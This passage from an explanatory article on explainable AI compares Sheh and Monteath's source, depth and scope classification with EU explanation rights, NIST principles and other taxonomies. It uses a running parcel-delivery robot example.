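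The law requires less depth than they do. The explanation must allow people to understand which of their data the company used, which is attribute identity. The Court of Justice added that the Vienna court could consider it sufficient to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which would be a counterfactual explanation and so attribute use. The Vienna court had also asked whether the company must disclose where its parameters came from, but the ruling does not list this among the things the company must explain. The right is therefore mainly to a justification at attribute depth.

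Counterfactuals complicate the comparison on source. Dun & Bradstreet could find them by running its real scoring program on altered data. Sheh and Monteath would class this method as post-hoc because it relies on sampling, but the answers would still be true of the procedure the company had used. The judges seem to have cared more about whether an explanation is accurate than about how the company obtains it.

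If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the Court of Justice requires it to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at risk was incompatible with the GDPR. A company may therefore need two explanations of the same decision, a short one for the customer and a fuller one for the authority.

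Model depth is more likely to matter to authorities than to customers. The GDPR allows data protection authorities to obtain all the information they need for their work, which could include training records. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, gives the AI Office similar powers over the systems it supervises directly. The office can order companies to explain their systems and to keep the data and documents it needs.

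*Article 86* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, gives individuals a separate right to an explanation. They can ask for one when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article doesn't mention training, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

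Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain. A European Union amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, including the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the uses covered by Article 86, those rules will not apply until 2 December 2027, so people may have a right to explanations of high-risk systems before the rules that define such systems take effect. Systems already on the market by that date are mostly exempt from the Act unless their designs change significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

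Neither right would normally help someone hit by the parcel robot. The robot's choice of route does not evaluate that person or use their data, and Article 86 does not cover parcel delivery. A delivery robot would more likely fall under the EU's machinery rules. The text issued by the Council of the European Union (2026) provides for new health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements will have to reflect the AI Act's duties to keep logs and report serious incidents. An investigator could use those logs but would still have to work out why the robot acted as it did.

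### Standards and practice

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that a system should give reasons for its outputs. The intended audience should be able to understand those reasons, and they should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should also operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

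The requirement for accurate reasons corresponds to Sheh and Monteath's concern with source, and the requirement for understandable reasons corresponds to the questions of presentation that they leave to others. Their scheme has no equivalent of the principle about operating conditions. Under that principle, if the parcel robot meets 40 people, it should tell its operator that none of its demonstrations had more than 14. An explanation could have the right source, depth and scope and still omit that warning.

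Practitioners often lack such guidance. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 people who work on machine learning at 11 companies, nine of them German. Customers, managers and regulators asked for explanations, as did data scientists who wanted to improve their own models. Four interviewees cited legal or regulatory requirements.

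For technical and legal audiences, data scientists often used SHAP or LIME, a tool that fits a simple model around one case. These methods mostly supply attribute identity, and a customer would not necessarily learn from them what change would have led to a different result. Two interviewees used rules, and one of them also gave "what if" explanations, which come closer to what the Court of Justice suggested. One interviewee emphasised explaining the data used to build a model, a step towards model depth.

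Habiba and colleagues found no standard method for explaining systems to end users. Ten interviewees had difficulty communicating with people outside the field, and seven mentioned the lack of standardised approaches. The sample is too small to show how common each practice is, but the interviews suggest that people often start with the available tool and adapt the explanation to its output. Sheh and Monteath want them to start with what the application needs.

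Later interviews had similar results. In *Explainability Requirements Engineering in AI-enabled Systems*, Mancine, Braga and Bulcão-Neto (2026) report that AI specialists still deal with explainability case by case and struggle to decide how much explanation different people need. Mancine et al. also found more research on asking people what they want than on writing requirements down or checking that a system meets them.

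### A requirement for the robot after a collision

No one can test the requirement "The robot shall be explainable." *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) describes how engineers have to turn such general qualities into specific functions. Its example is a smart home meant to improve comfort, which might dim the lights when its user is tired. For the parcel robot, one such function would be recording every comparison its program makes when choosing a route.

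Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, offer a pattern for the rest. Engineers specify what needs explaining, to whom and in what circumstances. They also choose a level, such as one case or average behaviour. The requirement is then

$$Q_E(M) \ge \epsilon$$

Here M is the means of producing the explanation, such as a piece of software, and Q is a measure of the explanation's quality. The people who will receive the explanation choose the minimum quality, ε. In one example, a nurse competes with a hospital robot for the same medical kit and gives each explanation of who wins a rating from 1 to 5. The software meets the requirement if its average rating is at least ε, which could be 4.

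Ratings would be a poor test after a collision, because people can feel that they understand a system they can't predict. The experiments with heatmaps and saliency maps showed this. Sheh and Monteath point out that different kinds of explanation need different measures, but leave the measures to future work. The parcel robot is simple enough to show what they could look like.

Suppose there are 9 people in the corridor and the battery is at 27%. The robot takes S because 27% is below 30%, and it bumps into someone. An explanation is needed for why the robot entered the corridor and for why it didn't stop in time. If a separate program controls the brakes, that program needs its own explanation requirement. Three people have different questions about the choice of route.

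| Who asks | Question | Explanation needed | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Why did it enter a crowded corridor? | Introspective, attribute use, justification | Change the battery threshold to 40% in a copy of the program and replay the trip. The explanation must now give 40% as the threshold. |
| Safety engineer | Where did the 30% that decided this trip come from? | Introspective, model, justification | Someone outside the team finds a dated record of who chose the 30% and why, and can rebuild the other threshold, 6, from the stored demonstrations. |
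| Building manager | When would it do this again? | Introspective, attribute use, teaching | People who have read the explanation predict the route in 20 new situations. Each must get at least 18 right. |

The investigator's test checks the source of the explanation. At 27% battery, the robot takes S whether the threshold is 30% or 40%, so changing the threshold doesn't affect its behaviour on this trip. An explanation module that only has data from past trips can't detect the change and will give the same answer as before. Researchers ran a similar test when they randomised a network's weights to see whether its saliency maps changed.

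A module could still pass by reading the threshold from the program and then making up its own account of how the program used it. The developers should therefore also have the program log each comparison as it makes it. For this trip, the investigator could then compare the explanation with log entries such as "9 is at least 6" and "27 is less than 30".

The engineer's question leads to the most useful finding. The record shows that whoever chose the 30% wanted to protect the battery, and that nobody had considered what might happen when a robot with little charge drove into a crowd. The engineer can't learn this from the log or the rule unless the company also kept the original reason. The requirement to keep such reasons therefore has to be in place before any accident.

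For the manager's test, the 20 situations should include five of each combination of crowded or uncrowded corridor and high or low battery. The robot takes L only in the five with a crowd and enough charge. Someone who thinks it always avoids crowds will get the five crowded, low-battery cases wrong and score 15, as will someone who always answers S, who will miss the five cases where the robot takes L. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of reaching 18. Readers who have learned only a rough version of the rule will therefore fail. Several readers should take the test so that one unusually quick person doesn't decide the result.

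Once everyone knows why the robot entered the corridor, the company has to show that it has fixed the problem. Sheh and Monteath treat how "repairable" a system is as a separate property and leave it to future work. Retraining on the failed case may sometimes be enough. In other applications, people may need proof that all similar errors are gone and that the system still works in the cases it used to handle correctly.

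Suppose the developers add a condition that makes the robot wait when at least 6 people are in the corridor and the battery is below 30%. Crowds of 0 to 40 people and whole battery percentages from 0 to 100 give 4,141 possible situations. A program can check them all in a moment and confirm that the robot now waits in 1,050 of them and chooses the same route as before in the other 3,091. A neural network that chooses routes from camera images has far too many possible inputs to check this way. Its developers would have to prove mathematically that only the intended decisions had changed, or rely on statistics from test runs, the kind of evidence that led Sheh and Monteath to urge caution.

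## How does this classification compare with others?

In 1991, long before Sheh and Monteath's classification, Southwick distinguished three ways for an expert system to explain its reasoning. Southwick's example is a program that has attributed a dead engine to a clogged fuel filter. A reasoning trace lists the facts and rules behind the conclusion, here the user's report of a splutter and a rule connecting spluttering with the filter. A strategic explanation describes how the program approached the problem. It had three engine subsystems to check and started with the fuel system because the symptoms suggested a fault there. A deep explanation gives the mechanism, in this case that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor.

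In Sheh and Monteath's terms, the reasoning trace is an introspective justification at attribute depth, and it shows attribute use because it includes the rule. The strategic explanation falls into the same cell, since the program did start with the fuel system for the reason it gives. But developers have to store different knowledge for each. NEOMYCIN, a successor to MYCIN, kept its problem-solving strategy apart from its medical rules so that it could explain the strategy. If a user asked why it was asking about a recent hospital stay, it could answer that it was rounding out the diagnosis by looking into the patient's medical history. A customer who specified only the cell could receive a program that can state its rules but can't explain its line of questioning.

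Deep explanations only partly overlap with model explanations. XPLAIN generated its rules from the reasons it recorded, so those reasons belong to both categories. But Southwick allows the extra information in a deep explanation to come from another database. The car program could reach its diagnosis by a rule of thumb and then look up how filters work. Its explanation would be correct about engines but wouldn't show how the program used its inputs or where its rule came from, so neither attribute depth nor model depth describes it well. Southwick's categories, in turn, have no place for an explanation such as "Fred's trip set the threshold", because people wrote the rules of expert systems by hand.

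### Four ways to build a taxonomy

By the early 2020s, there were too many classifications. Speith's *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (2022) examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four approaches to classification.

Some researchers classify methods by how they work, for example by whether they alter the inputs or use the network's structure. Speith thinks this suits people who want to develop new methods. Others classify by result, such as a ranking of inputs, a surrogate model or a set of examples, which suits people choosing a method for an application. A conceptual taxonomy uses several largely independent dimensions and gives researchers an overview of the field. Mixed taxonomies combine all of these in one diagram. Speith recommends them for newcomers but warns that they can make overlapping categories look mutually exclusive.

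The papers are inconsistent in how they classify LIME, a tool that fits a simple model around one case. They put it under surrogate models, explanation by simplification or feature importance. The first two are names for the same category, while the third describes what people usually read off the simple model. In the mixed taxonomies, LIME could plausibly belong to all four categories at the lowest level.

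Two papers classify a pair of methods in opposite ways. McDermid and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as based on perturbation, meaning altered inputs, and Integrated Gradients as based on gradients. Samek and Müller put Integrated Gradients under perturbation and DeepLIFT under methods that exploit the network's structure. Both classifications are reasonable, because Integrated Gradients calculates gradients inside the network for a series of altered inputs, and DeepLIFT passes scores back through the network's layers but measures them against a reference input. A taxonomy that allows only one label per method therefore leaves out part of how each one works.

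Sheh and Monteath's conceptual taxonomy avoids some of this problem because it can classify each explanation separately. For example, the source of a LIME explanation is post-hoc, but its depth depends on what the user is shown. The depth is attribute identity if LIME shows only which inputs had the largest weights, and attribute use if it also shows where its simple model switches from one answer to the other.

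The eleven papers shared only three distinctions: whether people can understand the model as built or need a separate method to explain it, whether a method works on every type of model, and whether it explains one output or the whole model. None of these covers how training produced the model. Speith also suggests adding fidelity, which is how well an explanation represents what happens inside the model. Sheh and Monteath had made much the same distinction four years earlier and called it source.

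### Yao: what the explanation lets people change

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, starts from a philosophical account of causation in which X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or its probability. On this account, an explanation is useful because it identifies something people can change, and Yao sorts explanations into four types by what that thing is.

The parcel robot's collision illustrates them. With 9 people in the corridor and 27% battery, the robot took the corridor and bumped into someone. A diagnostic explanation identifies the mechanism behind this outcome, which is that the robot entered the corridor because its battery was below the 30% threshold. An expectation explanation describes a general pattern, that the robot enters crowded corridors whenever its battery is below 30%. An explication succeeds if it makes an output understandable to a particular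 person. A role explanation places the robot in its social setting. It might cover why the robot is allowed to drive unsupervised among people in the building, who can stop it and which regulations apply.

Sheh and Monteath's classification has no cell for the role explanation. Yao compares studying AI models alone to an air crash investigation that examines only the flight recorder. Investigators also examine the pilots, the maintenance crews and the operating procedures, and they recommend changes. After the collision, the building's managers might do more good by closing the corridor to robots at lunchtime than by changing a threshold, but they couldn't learn whether to close it from an account of the robot's rule or its training.

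Yao's types are less helpful for judging where an explanation came from. Yao lists LIME and Shapley values as diagnostic methods, which are supposed to reveal mechanisms inside the model, although both can work from inputs and outputs alone. Some other examples, such as regulation and removing bias from a dataset, are ways to control or improve a system rather than explanations of it. They are included because Yao classifies by intervention, but this means that someone could meet a requirement for an "expectation explanation" by making a robot sturdier, without explaining anything about it.

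### The scorecard: how much the user can work out

Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, rank explanations by how well they help users make sense of an AI system for themselves. The parcel robot could reach the seven levels of their scorecard as follows.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surface features | "People and battery." |
| 2 | Instances of success | A trip on which the detour saved time |
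| 3 | Instances of failure | A trip on which the robot got stuck in a crowd |
| 4 | AI reasoning | "At least 6 people and at least 30% battery gives L." |
| 5 | Diagnosis of failures | "It got stuck because 25% battery is below 30%, so the rule sent it into the crowd." |
| 6 | Exploration | A screen on which users change the crowd and the battery and see the route change |
| 7 | Interactive adaptation | Users mark needless detours, and both the rule and its explanations improve |

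A system receives the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches, even if it skips the levels below. Hoffman and colleagues scored 34 systems, selected from 165 articles on explainable AI. Eleven of the systems reached level 6 or 7, more than the researchers had expected, but many offered only surface features. Only 11 of the 165 articles reported experiments with people.

The scorecard treats failures separately, whereas Sheh and Monteath would put a success and a failure in the same cell. It also gives credit for letting users explore and correct a system. But its levels don't depend on whether an explanation accurately describes the system. For example, one hospital system explained its predictions with two- or three-line programs that researchers had derived from black-box models. Hoffman and colleagues scored these at level 4, "Here's how it decides", while Sheh and Monteath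 would call them post-hoc.

The order of the levels is also debatable. A robot that diagnoses one failure ranks above a robot that displays its whole rule, although the rule would better help a building manager predict next week's trips. Hoffman and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether higher levels give people a better understanding.

They also criticise Sheh and Monteath, saying it is unclear how source, depth and scope qualify as dimensions, even though one can sort examples into them. This is partly fair, because the chart's axes have arbitrary scales and scope has only two named values. Source is easier to defend as a dimension, because explanations can draw on the decision process to different degrees. For writing requirements, it matters little whether the categories are called dimensions, as long as people can use them consistently.

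### Wachowiak and colleagues: what the user needs

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation Types and Need Indicators in HAI*, surveyed research on people working with robots and other agents. They distinguish introspective explanations, the kind that explainability researchers typically study, from assistive explanations, which help users with their own tasks. The parcel robot gives an assistive explanation if it tells someone, "The post room closes at five, so bring your return parcel down before then." Sheh and Monteath's dimensions fit this sentence poorly because it does not explain one of the robot's decisions.

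Wachowiak and colleagues also classify what makes an explanation necessary. The cause may lie in the agent's behaviour, such as a surprising detour, in the user's state of mind or in something external to both. Their classification helps developers decide when the robot should speak, but not whether the explanation should come from the robot's rule or could come from an observer's guess.

### Raza and colleagues: five axes for language-model agents

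The most elaborate of these schemes is in *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), which classifies transparency for agents built on language models along five axes.

The "what" axis has seven items: the agent's goal, its beliefs, its plans, its memory, its exchanges with tools, the policies that constrain it, and outcomes. The "why" axis has six objectives, including faithfulness and auditability. The "how" axis has five families of mechanism, from reasoning traces to signed logs. The "when" axis has three stages, which are before deployment, during a run and after a run. The "who" axis has five audiences, from end users to people the system affects indirectly. Choosing one item on each axis gives 7 × 6 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 3,150 combinations, compared with Sheh and Monteath's eight.

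Raza and colleagues also propose that an agent produce a record of each decision, called the Minimal Explanation Packet. It contains a summary of the plan with rejected alternatives, the inputs and outputs of every tool, references to evidence, any safety rules that applied, and signatures with timestamps. Before the system releases a decision, software checks that the packet is signed and matches the original log, that the agent's actions follow its plan closely enough, and that measured differences between groups of people stay within a limit. If any check fails, the system alerts a human and rolls the decision back.

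This would have helped when the language-model agent sent a parcel to the wrong one of two budget meetings. An investigator would find both calendar entries in the packet and could see from the rejected alternatives whether the agent had considered Room 120. But the checks might not have prevented the wrong delivery. The agent's actions matched its plan to send the parcel to Room 310, and a signature would prove only that nobody had altered the log.

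Training has a marginal place in the scheme. It is not among the seven items to make transparent, although documents from the design stage can describe the training data. The scheme has no category for an explanation of which training experience taught the agent to pick the last meeting on a list. Raza and colleagues have not yet tested the scheme or the packet on working systems.

### What each scheme captures

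| Scheme | What it captures that source, depth and scope miss | What it misses that they capture |
|---|---|---|
| Southwick | Why the program tackled a problem in a particular order | Training data as the origin of a rule |
| Yao | Whether the listener understood, and whether the system should be doing the job | Whether an explanation comes from the decision process or an outside observer |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Failures, exploration and correction by users | Whether the explanation is true of the system, and how training shaped it |
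| Wachowiak and colleagues | Help with the user's task, and what created the need for it | Whether the information comes from the agent's own rule |
| Raza and colleagues | Goals, memory and tools, along with audience and timing | Which training experience produced the behaviour |

Developers can combine the schemes. For the wrong-meeting case, they could use the list by Raza and colleagues to specify that the agent's choice of room needs explaining, then use source, depth and scope to specify what kind of explanation would be sufficient.

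### Words that change meaning

Combining schemes is risky because they use the same words for different things.

| Word | Meaning for Sheh and Monteath | Meaning elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether an explanation is meant to account for particular decisions or to teach | For Speith, whether it covers one output or the whole model |
| Justification | An explanation of particular decisions | For Hoffman and colleagues, why developers designed the system as they did; for Yao, why using the system is acceptable |
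| Model explanation | An account of how training or background knowledge produced the model | For Southwick, an account based on cause and effect in the subject, such as how engines work |
| Depth | How far back the explanation goes | For Hoffman and colleagues, how much it supports the user's own reasoning |
| Introspective | Drawn from the process that made the decision | For Wachowiak and colleagues, the usual kind of explanation, as opposed to help with a task |
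| Post-hoc | Built with no more information than an observer could have | For Speith, produced for a model that is already trained, even by a method that reads its internal values |

"Model" has a further meaning in the title *Interpreting Agentic Systems: Beyond Model Explanations to System-Level Accountability*, where it refers to a single model, as opposed to a system that also has tools and memory. "Policy" can also be misread, because Raza and colleagues mostly use it for the safety rules and other constraints placed on an agent, not for the agent's own rule for choosing actions.

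These differences could affect contracts. If a customer asks the parcel robot's developers for "a justification of the model", one team might trace the 6-person threshold to Fred's trip, which Sheh and Monteath would call a model explanation. Another might write a memo arguing that the building needs a delivery robot. Published definitions could support both answers, so a contract should define each term or give an example of an acceptable answer.

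### Do the dimensions cover every explanation?

Sheh and Monteath propose that their dimensions "cover the full space of explanations". If this means that every explanation can be classified on each dimension, scope meets the claim, because any explanation that isn't a justification counts as teaching. Depth is harder to apply. A robot might tell someone waiting for a parcel, "The corridor is full because a conference has just ended." That may be what the person wants to know, but it explains the corridor, not the robot. Southwick excludes such explanations of the world from the start. Sheh and Monteath mention them but don't say how to classify their depth.

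The claim could also mean that the dimensions capture every important difference between explanations. We can test this by looking for explanations that fall in the same cell but aren't interchangeable.

Format is the easiest omission for Sheh and Monteath to defend. Their classification would put the robot's explanation in the same cell whether it stated its thresholds in a sentence or drew them on a chart. Speith wants a taxonomy to include output format because it affects who can use an explanation, and suggests, for example, that text may take too long to read when someone has to decide quickly. Sheh and Monteath say they left presentation out on purpose because other researchers had already covered it well. This is reasonable for a developer checking whether a technique can supply the thresholds at all.

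This reply is less convincing for differences in audience. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) proposes varying explanations for developers, regulators, domain experts and end users, and treats understanding, practical usefulness and faithful reasoning as separate dimensions. Sheh and Monteath would put understanding under presentation. But they also require an introspective explanation to keep its meaning, and they say that whether an explanation is meaningful depends on the context. Suppose the robot recognised a crowd by the share of its laser readings shorter than two metres. A robotics engineer could understand a threshold on that share, but most people waiting for parcels could not. The same explanation could then count as introspective for the engineer and not for the others, so the scheme does depend on the audience.

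Contrast is harder to dismiss as presentation, because it changes which information the explanation gives. Suppose the robot took the corridor on Monday with 2 people and 70% battery, and again on Tuesday with 8 people and 20% battery. On Wednesday, with 8 people and 70% battery, it takes the detour. Someone who asks why Wednesday differed from Monday needs to hear about the crowd, while someone who asks about Tuesday instead needs to hear about the battery. Both answers are introspective justifications that show attribute use, but neither answers the other question. Tim Miller's review of the social sciences, which Speith and Yao both cite, found that people prefer explanations that make such contrasts. Sheh and Monteath could reasonably reply that the contrast belongs to the question, but a requirement would then have to state the question as well as the cell.

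Timing matters for similar reasons. If the robot announces "My battery is low, so I'm coming through" before entering the corridor, people can step aside. After a collision, the same sentence can help only an investigator. Southwick noted in 1991 that people may question an expert system during a consultation, after it or independently of any consultation. Rosenfeld and Richardson's *Explainability in human–agent systems* includes "when" among its five basic questions, along with why, who, what and how.

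*Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) lists signs that it is time to give an explanation. Its online study found 17 in users' behaviour, 8 in system events and 14 in emotions or physical reactions. Participants reported these signs themselves, so the list doesn't show how reliably software could detect them.

Sheh and Monteath's claim is therefore too broad as worded. It is more defensible if limited to the information in explanations of a system's own decisions, which was their subject. Even then, the cells record what kind of information an explanation contains, and people still have to specify which decision and which contrast they mean.

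### What would make one taxonomy better?

Adding a dimension for every omission would make the classification unwieldy. Speith objects that nobody can keep track of the more than 30 dimensions in a list by Sokol and Flach. Even with only two values each, 30 dimensions would give more than a billion combinations. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023) try to unify the field by surveying earlier surveys in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*. Speith recommends a taxonomy of moderate size with categories that may overlap. To make it useful in practice, researchers would add a searchable database of classified methods and a series of questions that leads people to a suitable method.

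Yao thinks a good taxonomy should show how to judge whether an explanation has succeeded. A diagnostic explanation succeeds if changing what it identifies changes the output, and an explication succeeds if the listener understands. Sheh and Monteath's categories don't include such tests.

A taxonomy can also start from what people ask for. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) asked 84 people about the three programs they had used most recently, then sorted the needs it found in several rounds. This ensures that the categories match real demands. But users of everyday software may never think to ask for training records, which an investigator would need after an accident.

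The best scheme therefore depends on the decision it has to support. Sheh and Monteath's scheme is most useful for decisions that developers can't easily reverse, such as whether to keep training records.

### Would two people choose the same cell?

Each of these uses requires different people to classify the same explanation the same way. Hoffman and colleagues checked this for their scorecard. Two raters at first agreed on only about 50% of the systems, and discussion raised this to 70%. A third rater then joined, and the group revised the definitions and some scores. Agreement between pairs of raters rose to 70–87%, and a final discussion brought it to 100%.

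The three raters revised the definitions while scoring the same systems, so the last figure shows that they could settle their differences, but not that new raters would agree. Some inconsistency may also remain. The article describes two image-search systems in nearly the same terms, with both showing saliency maps and letting users mark which results are correct, yet one scores 6 and the other 7.

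There seems to be no comparable test of source, depth and scope. Raters would also need to know how the system had produced each explanation and what it was for, because they couldn't tell either from the wording.

Small disagreements on each dimension would add up. If two raters agreed 90% of the time on each dimension, and their disagreements were independent, they would choose the same cell 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), compared with 12.5% if they guessed at random. To choose the same cell 90% of the time, they would have to agree on each dimension about 96.5% of the time. They would probably disagree most about scope, because it depends on intent.

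### How far researchers have taken up the scheme

Researchers have cited the scheme more than they have used it. The review by Anjomshoae and colleagues used Sheh's 2017 categories rather than source, depth and scope. Sheh and Monteath were writing for the field of requirements engineering, and *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?*, a survey of that field, includes their article.

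Hoffman and colleagues discuss the scheme but don't adopt it. They also say it sorts explanations partly by intended beneficiary, which Sheh and Monteath chose not to do. None of the four later schemes described above uses source, depth and scope as its categories. By comparison, Rosenfeld and Richardson's taxonomy has 194 citations in Scopus, although a paper can cite it without using it to classify explanations.

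Even researchers who trace behaviour to training data seldom call the results "model explanations". They mostly use terms such as "influence functions" and "data attribution".
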